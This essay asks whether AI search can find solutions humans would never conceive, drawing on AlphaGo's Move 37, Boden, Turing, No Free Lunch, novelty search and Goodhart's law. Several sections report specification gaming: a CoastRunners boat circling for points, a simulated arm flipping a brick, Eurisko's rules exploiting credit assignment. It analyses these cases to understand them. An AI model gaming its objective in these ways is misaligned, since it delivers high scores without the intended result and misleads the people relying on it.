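# Can AI search find solutions humans would never conceive?

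## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Many AI systems work by search: they generate candidate solutions, score them, and use the scores to generate more. Researchers have applied the method to board games, engineering parts, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and the results sometimes surprise the people who set up the search.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts had not expected the 37th move of the game, which AlphaGo played. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

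Nine months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that steered a boat in CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The boat circled in a lagoon and never finished the race. It knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

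Both results scored well and surprised people who knew the game. The questions are whether such searches can find solutions that achieve the intended goal and that people would not have found, and how much of the apparent ingenuity comes from faults in the scoring.

### Terms

A hypothetical school wants a weekly timetable in which teachers have few idle hours between lessons. Every class must also get all its lessons, and no teacher can be in two rooms at once. Together, these requirements make up the goal, meaning what the designers want.

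A programmer turns part of the goal into a number, such as the total idle hours between each teacher's first and last lesson of the day. Lower totals are better. The objective is this number, the score that guides the search. The evaluator is the short program that reads a timetable and adds up the hours. In other settings, the evaluator may be the rules of a game, a simulator, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a person or another AI model.

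The search fills a thousand timetable grids at random, each five days by six hours. It then scores every grid, keeps the best fifty, makes copies of those with some lessons swapped, and repeats these steps. This is a crude form of evolution. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, also counts as search, and so does tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves.

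Now suppose the programmer forgot to check for clashes. A teacher with lessons at nine and eleven has an idle hour at ten. Moving the eleven o'clock lesson to nine, when the teacher is already teaching, removes the idle hour. The search will eventually try this and keep it, because the score improves. The double-booked timetable is an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well on the objective without meeting the goal. Researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

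The school's habits shape the search as well. People chose the five-by-six grid and decided that idle hours were the problem to solve, and they may have started the search from last year's timetable to save time. Anything people supply that tilts a search towards some candidates is a human prior. Those who supply it deserve part of the credit for the result, but it also limits what the search can find. A ten-day cycle might suit the school much better than a weekly one, but this search can't propose one because its grid covers only a single week.

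### Three readings of "never conceive"

The phrase "humans would never conceive it" can mean that humans had not conceived the solution, that they would not have conceived it within a realistic time, or that they could not conceive it even in principle. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

The claim that humans had not conceived a solution is the easiest to support and the least interesting. Supporting it means comparing the solution with the reference set, the body of human work used to judge its novelty. Almost any random filling of the school's grid would pass this test. The comparison is also never quite complete, because people drop ideas without publishing them.

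The claim that humans would not have found a solution is about a world in which the machine never ran, so the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence is probably a record of many able people who worked for years on the same problem, wanted the same thing from a solution, and did not find the one the machine found. This evidence is weaker if few people tried or if nobody cared much about the answer.

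Experts' predictions are also useful evidence if they were made beforehand and concern what humans might think of. Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave AlphaGo and Lee Sedol equal chances before their match, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, but that forecast was about who would win, not which moves a human might have thought of. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is more relevant, but it only shows that a human choice would be rare. Google gave the same odds for Lee Sedol's own 78th move in the fourth game, which he found during play.

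Independent rediscovery is the most direct evidence against the claim that humans would not have conceived a solution. If a person who has not seen the machine's answer reaches it a year later, the machine only found it first.

Taken literally, the claim that humans could not conceive a solution is false for nearly anything that can be written down. A Go board has 361 points, so a beginner can list every legal placement of a stone, but in 2016 professionals had no reason to pick the one AlphaGo played. With unlimited patience, a person could write out every possible timetable, or every proof up to a given length. The claim has content only if "conceive" means something like grasping why the solution works, and the evidence for that comes from what happens after people see it.

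If people quickly understand a solution, that is strong evidence against the claim that humans could not have conceived it, but weak evidence against the claim that they would not have, because following a solution is usually far easier than finding one. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, since new ideas can look obvious once they have arrived, as a writer for IAI, a philosophy and ideas website, remarks. Players can also learn from a move they would not have tried. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, said in a statement on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played Move 37, and he credited AlphaGo's style with freeing human players from their traditions.

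Only a lasting failure to understand a solution would support the claim that humans could not have conceived it, and even that failure would be hard to interpret. A proof that runs to millions of lines may be too long for people to follow even if they could understand each step.

### What people miss and later grasp

Able scientists have repeatedly missed options that their successors took up. The philosopher Kyle Stanford built an argument on such cases in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, and he summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. His leading example is mechanics, which passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to the present one. At each stage, Stanford argues, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories. Scientists missed those theories because they had not thought of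 them, not because they had considered and rejected them.

Stanford finds the same pattern in many fields and infers that it still holds today. On his view, our best theories probably have serious rivals that fit the current evidence equally well but that nobody has yet imagined. He calls these rivals unconceived alternatives.

Samuel Ruhmkorff disputes this inference in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), denying that history provides evidence of such rivals in particular domains of science. Stanford concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence, not proof. But the question about AI search needs only the argument's more modest claim about the past, that people who had the relevant evidence regularly missed options that later people could understand. About two thousand years separate Aristotle from Newton, so "would not have conceived it within a realistic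 time" was true of many generations.

The same record cannot show that there are alternatives humans could not conceive, because humans eventually conceived every alternative in it. Any that were beyond human reach would be missing. John Stuart Mill, whom Stanford quotes, suspected that there were probably a thousand more hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". But his reason was that nothing in our experience resembles them, which could change as our experience grows.

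Stanford writes about fundamental theories, so applying his point to searches for Go moves or school timetables is an analogy, though it seems a fair one. If whole communities of scientists overlook theories in fields they have studied for centuries, there may well be solutions left for a search to find by trying candidates no person has a reason to try.

### Kinds of novelty

Finding something in a gap doesn't show how new it is, or to whom. The usual terms come from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Creativity in a Nutshell* distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creativity, for "psychological") from ideas that are new to history (H-creativity). Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is imaginative and new to the girl, although Shakespeare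 had it first.

Programs can be in the girl's position. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) mentions some that arrived at scientific generalisations people had discovered centuries earlier. That is an achievement, but it is not evidence that search goes beyond human work. Such evidence requires historical novelty, which means being new to everyone.

Boden also sorts creativity by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the style, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Her example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which required him to drop chemists' assumption that organic molecules were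 strings of carbon atoms.

The claim that humans "could not conceive" a solution is often true, but only relative to a particular way of thinking. Boden writes that some thoughts are unthinkable within a given way of thinking, but that ways of thinking can change, sometimes very fast. A chemist who assumed that carbon atoms formed only strings could not conceive of a carbon ring until he dropped that assumption.

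Searches have the same restriction. The timetable program searches within a five-day grid, so it can't produce a ten-day cycle unless someone changes the grid. Some evolutionary programs alter their own rules, but Boden points out that the higher-level rules that make those changes stay fixed. She also admits that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, since any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that the old rule excluded.

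Whether a move counts as exploration or transformation also depends on which rules we mean. Move 37 obeyed the rules of Go, so it was exploration with respect to them. But Fan Hui thought it went against what Go teachers had taught, and with respect to that teaching it looks more like transformation. So we can learn little from the label "transformational" about how far a machine has gone until we know which rules it broke.

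### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If that is true of all computers, anything a search finds was already in its instructions, and the question is settled before any evidence is examined.

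Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed that the machines of Lovelace's day had given her no reason to expect more of them. But he noted that she had not written that a machine can *only* do what we order, and that others had added the "only". He then answered two other versions of Lovelace's objection. One holds that a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing asked in reply who can be sure that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The other holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had calculated in a hurry and made wrong assumptions. He expected the critic to answer that such surprises reflect a creative act by the observer and are no credit to the machine. He responded that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the surprise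 comes from a machine, a person or a book.

Turing thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, that a mind which knows a fact also knows all its consequences. This part of his reply bears most on search, because someone who writes down the rules of Go, or the formula for idle hours, has fixed which candidates will score well but still does not know which ones they are. Finding them takes work, which the search does. Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

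Turing's reply shows that a machine can produce something its makers did not foresee, but not that the result will be any good. Exploits can surprise people as easily as discoveries can. The circling in the lagoon surprised OpenAI in exactly the way Turing described, because nobody had worked out that the layout of the targets made circling a high-scoring strategy.

There is a separate dispute about whether a machine that surprises us is therefore creative. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that producing new, useful and surprising output is not enough, and sets out ten requirements, including that the machine observe the consequences of its actions and revise its knowledge accordingly. Because that argument is about the machine rather than the solution, one can judge whether a solution is new and whether it works without settling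 it.

### Novelty and validity

A solution is valid if it meets the goal, and not merely the objective. Novelty is a separate property, and the two can occur in any combination:

| | Valid: meets the goal | Invalid: scores well, misses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Move 37 | The boat's circuit in the lagoon |
| Familiar | A timetable that puts each teacher's lessons in one block, as the school did last year | A timetable that double-books a teacher, a mistake every school knows |

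People tend to overlook the possibility of a novel exploit, as if showing that a result cheats also showed that it was unoriginal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reject that idea. For someone who is testing a learning algorithm, they write, an exploit is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it had. One of their cases is a simulated robot whose designers wanted it to put a red block on top of a blue one, and who rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down. (How novel such tricks are is a separate matter. OpenAI reported that the lagoon was unexpected, which is weaker than reporting that no player had ever tried it.)

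Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on a single spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. This seems too pessimistic for Go, because if the goal is to win under the rules, a legal move that helps to win meets it. Their concern is reasonable for other problems, such as school timetables. Suppose the search reduces teachers' idle hours by giving one class all its mathematics on Monday, which none of the school's written requirements forbid. Whether this is a clever timetable or an exploit depends on a preference that the head teacher may not have known she had until she saw the result.

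An optimist about AI search will point to Move 37 and a sceptic to the boat, and each can accept the other's example. They disagree mostly about how often a search produces valid novelties and how often it produces novel exploits, how much the results depended on the human prior, and how valuable the valid novelties are. The sceptic could accept that a thousand new timetables were all novel and valid, and still be unconvinced because each saved only one teacher five minutes a week.

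## Theory: what search can reach without human guidance

One reason to expect AI search to find valid new solutions is that people examine so few of the candidates. Large problems have far more possible solutions than anyone could look at, and people sample them unevenly, starting from what they were taught and what worked last time. A search guided only by scores does not start from what people were taught, so its choices need not cluster where people's do. If good solutions lie outside the region where people usually look, such a search can find them.

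This leaves open whether any good solutions exist out there, and whether the search would reach them in a reasonable time. A class with thirty different lessons to fit into thirty weekly hours has about 2.7 × 10³² possible timetables. No school has tried more than a handful, and a program that scored a million timetables a second would need roughly 600 million times the age of the universe to try them all. The program too can search only a tiny part of the space, and whether it finds anything good depends on which part it searches.

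### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for trusting search over human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up search and learning.

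Rich Sutton's first example in "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. The methods that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

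These cases are good evidence that hand-built knowledge can hold a program back. They say less about novelty, since a program that transcribes speech more accurately than its rivals has not found a transcription nobody would have thought of. Nor did the human prior disappear. Speech systems learn from huge collections of recordings, and Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. (AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by self-play alone, did without human games but still had the rules of Go.)

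A more recent case fits the question better. Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, discusses a single operation, eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y), that he found by exhaustive search. With the number 1, he reports, it can generate every standard function on a scientific calculator. Some of this is easy to check by hand:

- Setting y to 1 gives exp(x), because ln(1) is 0.
- eml(1, x) is e − ln(x). Applying exp to that and putting the result in the second slot gives eml(1, exp(e − ln(x))) = e − (e − ln(x)) = ln(x).
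- Subtraction follows, because eml(ln(x), exp(y)) = x − y.

Odrzywołek's program listed candidate operations and formulas built from each one, then compared the formulas' numerical values with those of the functions he wanted. Because rounding errors can produce false matches, he then verified the successful candidate at length by other means. He believes that before April 2026 most people would have called such an operation impossible. No survey supports this, and he also found earlier mathematical results that hinted at such an operation.

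He cites Sutton's lesson and goes further, suggesting that genuinely new knowledge always comes from "brute-force search in disguise". Yet he also writes that for a decade the same programme of searches had only rediscovered known results, and it looked as if people had already found everything there was to find. So a search can go beyond the region people usually explore and still, most of the time, produce nothing new.

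### No free lunch

Removing human habits from a search does not make it free of bias, according to a theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). The paper considers searches over a finite set of candidates with a finite set of possible scores. A search scores one candidate at a time, can use all earlier results to choose the next, and never scores the same candidate twice. Its performance is measured only from the scores it has seen. The paper proves that all such searches perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, so on this average an evolutionary search does no better than random guessing.

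The smallest interesting example has three candidates, a, b and c, each of which scores 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the scores. Two searches look for a 1. The fixed search tries a, then b, then c. The adaptive search tries c first, then b and then a if c scores 1, or a and then b if c scores 0.

| Scores of a, b, c | Fixed search sees | Tries to first 1 | Adaptive search sees | Tries to first 1 |
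|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Over the seven assignments that contain a 1, each search needs 11 tries in total. Across all eight assignments, each search produces each of the eight possible sequences of scores exactly once. The searches differ only in which assignment produces which sequence, so any measure based on those sequences must give the same average for every search. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states the general result that, if every assignment is equally likely, the observed scores have the same probability distribution for every search.

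This is because past scores carry no information about untried candidates. If c scores 1, four assignments remain possible, and b scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. The adaptive search therefore gains nothing by using c's score to choose its next candidate.

Suppose we know that scores never fall as we go from a to c. Only the assignments 0,0,0; 0,0,1; 0,1,1 and 1,1,1 are left. The adaptive search, which starts at c, finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one, for a total of 3 tries. The fixed search needs 6. On the other four assignments, the fixed search needs 5 tries and the adaptive search needs 8, so across all eight assignments both need 11. The adaptive search is better only if the problems we actually face are ones where scores never fall from a to c.

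One objection is that the world does not supply all problems equally often. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) records the complaint that the set of all possible functions contains many unnatural ones that would never arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all searches tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a problem in the set. The three assignments with exactly one 1 form such a set, and every search needs 6 tries in total across them. Practical problems probably don't form such a set. For example, swapping two lessons in a timetable usually changes the total idle hours only a little, and shuffling the scores among all timetables would destroy that regularity.

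Wolpert accepts this but argues that the theorem still matters. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that he never meant to claim that all problems are equally likely. A search performs well, he argues, to the extent that it matches the problems it meets. Knowing only that some problems are more likely than others does not tell us which search to use, so someone still has to argue that a particular search fits. His example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, on which he guesses that researchers have spent thousands of person-years. Their algorithms presumably work because they fit the kinds of route problem that interest those researchers.

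A search that ignores human examples is still biased, but its bias differs from people's. That may be enough for discovery, because it can lead the search to candidates people pass over. People are still responsible for much of the search's bias, because they choose the encoding (the form in which candidates are written), the changes the search may make, and the objective.

### Searching for novelty

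The objective can be the most harmful part of the prior. Researchers call an objective deceptive when it leads a search away from the solution. In a maze, for example, a robot's goal might be one metre beyond the end of a blind alley, while the route to it leads back out of the alley and round the far side of the maze. If the objective rewards robots for finishing close to the goal, those that drive into the blind alley score best, and the search breeds more of them. A robot that starts along the correct route finishes further away, so the search discards it.

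Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's answer, novelty search (2011), drops the objective and rewards robots for doing something new. It needs a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. In the maze, this could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. Run every robot in the current population and record its descriptor.
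2. Measure each robot's novelty as its average distance from its nearest neighbours, say the closest three, among the other robots and an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add robots that are novel enough to the archive, so that the search remembers where it has been.
4. Produce the next population by making altered copies of the most novel robots.

Suppose ten robots have already stopped in the blind alley, a few centimetres apart. An eleventh that stops there has a novelty of a few centimetres, while one that turns back and stops four metres away has a novelty of nearly four metres. The search therefore copies the robot that turned back, and some of the copies go further still. Once the archive covers the alley, a robot can score well only by going somewhere else. The search may eventually reach the goal without measuring the distance to it.

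Stepping stones are intermediate results that make a later one reachable. Stanley and Lehman argued in a later book that the stepping stones to a solution may look nothing like it, so selecting for closeness to the solution will miss them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) summarise this argument in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. Hughes and colleagues also cite POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that must cross them, and periodically moves agents between terrains. Agents that had learned on other terrains eventually solved some terrains that were too hard for direct optimisation. This supports the idea of stepping stones more than it supports novelty search alone, because POET's agents still had to perform well.

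The method also depends on a small space of behaviours. A maze ten metres square contains 400 squares with half-metre sides, and a search that favours empty squares will soon have visited most of those it can reach. If the descriptor recorded the robot's position at ten moments instead of one, there would be 400¹⁰ combinations, about 10²⁶. Nearly every robot would then count as novel, including those that spin on the spot in slightly different ways, so novelty would not guide the search. Choosing to record only the final position therefore builds a good deal of human knowledge about the problem into the search. Hughes and colleagues expect the same difficulty in domains as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, where a system could get stuck producing obscure theorems and useless molecules.

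### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Random noise is always new and never interesting. To exclude it, Hughes and colleagues define open-ended search relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be designs, proofs or versions of a Go program. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later artefact, number T, and ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence meets two conditions:

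- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning always has a bigger surprise ahead.
- **Learnability:** for any artefact T, having seen more of the earlier ones reduces the expected error, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random dots fails the test of novelty because, once the viewer has learned that the dots are random, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the test of learnability, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the viewer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept producing strategies during training that surprised experts, and people who studied its play improved their results against it.

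The definition does not require the artefacts to be useful. A system that produced an endless series of exploits would also qualify if studying the earlier ones made each new one easier to predict.

If the observer is human, the learnability condition does in a sense exclude solutions that no person could ever grasp. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. As a Go program trains, its style eventually becomes too strange to learn from, and an average player reaches this point earlier than a professional. The program plays no worse after that, and its moves remain valid. A different observer, such as an AI system with a larger memory, might go on learning from them. The definition covers which systems we can keep learning from, so it cannot show that search never goes beyond our understanding.

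Learning in this sense is also easier than understanding, because an observer only has to make better predictions after seeing more examples. People could learn to predict which kinds of design a program will produce without knowing why the designs work.

### Fixed vocabularies and fixed evaluators

A search can surprise its observers and still express everything in terms that people gave it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that almost all current AI discovery is of this kind. They describe a vocabulary gap, because systems recombine the concepts people supply and rarely invent new ones, and a verifier gap, because systems cannot judge whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value will show only in later work. (Their "verifier" is the evaluator.)

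Under one precise definition, a new concept is worth adding if it meets two conditions for a given family of tasks and a fixed search budget. First, it must shorten the total description of the solutions by more than the length of its own definition. For example, a concept that takes 20 symbols to define and saves 5 symbols in each of six programs shortens the total by 10 symbols. Second, it must bring within the budget the solutions to some tasks that previously had none within it.

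Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels by how much of their own search setup they can change. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Both systems are on the second level from the bottom, since people fix the evaluator and the language the programs are written in. DreamCoder is on the third because it turns fragments that recur in its programs into reusable functions, which changes the language of its later searches. People still choose its tasks and its evaluator. Cao and Yang place no system on the top level.

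Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician seemed to invent mathematical concepts by altering small programs at random. Observers credited the search, but Lenat later concluded that much of the program's apparent success came from its programming language, in which random changes happened to produce meaningful mathematics. His next program, Eurisko, could revise the rules it used to judge its own ideas, and some rules came to exploit the way it assigned credit.

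Cao and Yang call their framework mainly diagnostic and conceptual, and its top level may be empty partly because they set a very high bar for it. Their argument also limits novelty less than it first appears to, because a fixed vocabulary can express far more than people have written in it. Odrzywołek's operation was new, even though it uses only a subtraction, an exponential and a logarithm, all centuries old, and his program tested it against a list of functions he had fixed in advance. The advances missing on Cao and Yang's account are therefore the kind that Boden calls transformational.

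### When a system learns from its own successes

Language models raise a related worry, because they can train on their own best output. A model generates candidates, an evaluator accepts some of them, and the model trains on those and starts again. A model's support is the set of candidates to which it gives a probability above zero. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) proves that if no round of training adds anything to the support, the system can never discover a solution that was outside it at the start. The model never generates such a solution, so the evaluator never accepts it and the model never trains on it.

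Taken literally, this barely restricts a language model, which gives almost every string of text some tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore say that the relevant limit for such models is effective support, the candidates that have a non-negligible chance of appearing within the available computing budget. This limit is more realistic but less rigid, because training can shift it. Suppose a proof needs twelve unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of one in ten. The whole proof then has a probability of one in a trillion. If training on easier proofs raises the probability of each step to one half, the probability of the whole proof rises to one in 4,096. Training has then brought within reach a proof that was already in the literal support. Experiments that compare trained models with their base models can test whether this happens in practice.

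Training can also stop a system from finding a solution it could once have reached. In the simplest version of a model by Avestimehr and colleagues, each round multiplies a candidate's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the total to one. If an accepted solution keeps a score advantage of 1 over an undiscovered one, and the strength of training is also 1, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of e, about 2.7, every round. After ten rounds, the undiscovered solution is about 22,000 times less likely relative to the accepted one than it was at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the system then has a real chance of never finding it, however long it runs. Training on early successes makes the system less likely to try alternatives, much as teaching and habit do among people.

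They show that pulling the model back towards its original distribution in every round prevents this, because no candidate's probability can then fall below a fixed fraction of its original value. Pulling the model back does not add new candidates to the support, though, and they list mutation, composition, broader exploration and human guidance as ways to do that.

Even a system that keeps exploring needs more and more candidates for each new discovery, because it keeps generating solutions it has already found and the remaining ones are less likely. If the probability of the j-th most likely solution is inversely proportional to j^α, with α greater than 1, Avestimehr and colleagues find that the number of candidates needed for D distinct discoveries grows like D^α. With α equal to 2, ten times as many discoveries require a hundred times as many candidates.

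### What people cannot list in advance

Limits on what a search can reach are different from limits on what people can foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls the second problem "cognitive uncontainability". A person trying to predict what a more capable searcher might do can list every option they can think of and find that none works. In a rich domain, one with far more options than anyone can survey, this doesn't show that the searcher will fail, because it can find options missing from the list. Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives is similar but concerns the past.

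This is a good objection to arguments of the form "I can't think of a way, so there isn't one". It doesn't apply in domains small enough for us to list every option. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the full set of replies can force at least a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Go is a rich domain for us because we don't know perfect play. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that does, and it would learn nothing new from any version of the program.

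We can also establish some limits without listing every possible solution. Engineers can know that no power station will deliver more energy than it takes in without having imagined every possible design. Likewise, a teacher with twenty lessons of one hour each needs at least twenty separate hours in any valid timetable. No search can find a valid timetable that uses only nineteen, even if it examines candidates that would never occur to us.

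A system can also have limits even when we cannot predict what it will do. A beginner who plays a Go champion can't predict the champion's moves but can confidently predict the result. A very strong player may have weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which researchers looked for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo. The researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, even though the program had surprised professionals for years.

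We can rely on a limit of this kind only if it applies to what the search is doing. The twenty-hour minimum holds for every valid timetable, but the program from the school that forgot to check for clashes could still fit the teacher's twenty lessons into ten hours by booking two lessons into each hour.

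## Theory: why strong search also finds faults in its objective

If designers overlook good solutions, they probably also overlook exploits, which score well without reaching the goal. In an April 2020 post for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues called specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity". They argued that whether an agent's creativity leads to a Move 37 or a flipped block depends on whether the objective is right.

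A search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it meets the goal. A sceptic can therefore argue that if faults in the objective are easier to find than real solutions, most surprising high scores will come from exploits. A surprising result would then be weak evidence that the search had found a real solution.

### The flipped block

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017) describes the block experiment, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they kept a reward of 1 for a finished stack and added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. The evaluator counted the brick as grasped once it was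 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it.

In one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm could earn the grasping reward by turning the brick over, which is much easier than picking it up. In another, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

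Krakovna and colleagues see such an exploit as a good sign for the algorithm and blame the specification for it. They add that when the objective is slightly wrong, a better algorithm can produce a result further from what the designers intended, because it may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

The rewards for intermediate steps were meant to make the problem easier, but they introduced the faults. Popov and colleagues also found a way to help the arm without changing the objective. They started each attempt from a point in a successful run by a controller they had already trained, and the arm learned to stack with a reward only for a finished stack. This choice of starting points is also a human prior, but it added no new reward for the arm to exploit.

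### Why an exploit can be easier to find

The school timetable shows how a missing requirement can fill the top scores with exploits. Take one teacher with three lessons in a six-hour day, and put each lesson into an hour at random. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to do this. In 60 of them the teacher has no idle hours, which is a perfect score, but 36 of those 60 put two or more lessons in the same hour. The proportion rises as the teacher gets busier:

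| Lessons in the day | Assignments with a perfect score | Of these, double-booked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 4 | 292 | 220 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,716 | 1,476 | 86% |
| 6 | 11,476 | 10,756 | 94% |

A valid timetable for six lessons has to use every hour exactly once, so there are far fewer valid timetables than double-booked ones. An objective that fails to penalise double-booking therefore favours exploits more as the real problem gets harder. Some missing requirements do less damage, because high-scoring candidates may happen to meet them anyway.

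### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang quote both in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

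In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for noise that raises it. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The causal kind occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between the two, and the adversarial kind occurs when another agent with different aims exploits the measure.

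Regressional error is unavoidable but fairly easy to allow for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means reducing a high score by the amount that is probably due to luck. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

People usually check an objective against solutions they already know. A search that goes beyond those solutions may find something nobody has thought of, but it also reaches candidates for which nobody has checked that the objective still tracks the goal.

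### How much of a high score is real

Write each candidate's score as

score = true value + error.

Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a million candidates scores about 4.9 × 1.41 = 6.9.

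Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true value is about 3.4. A search that measured true values directly would have reached 4.9, so the error lowers the result by about 1.5. Still, only about one candidate in 3,400 is better than the winner. Under these assumptions, a high score overstates a candidate's value but is still a useful sign of a good one.

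Suppose only the error changes, so that it exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Its standard deviation falls to about 0.87, and the correlation between score and true value over all candidates rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.76. Someone who tested the objective on ordinary candidates would probably think it had improved. But among a million candidates, the largest error is typically a little over 100, while the largest true value is still about 4.9. The winner is therefore almost always a candidate with a very large error, and its true value averages about 0.04, barely better than that of a random candidate.

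The two cases differ in how quickly extreme errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on this model, points out that a normal variable at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least 5 above it. A top score is therefore much more likely to combine two fairly large contributions than to come from a single huge one, so only part of it is error. With the 1/x³ error, an error above 4 has a 51 percent chance of being above 5, so a huge score most likely comes from a single huge error.

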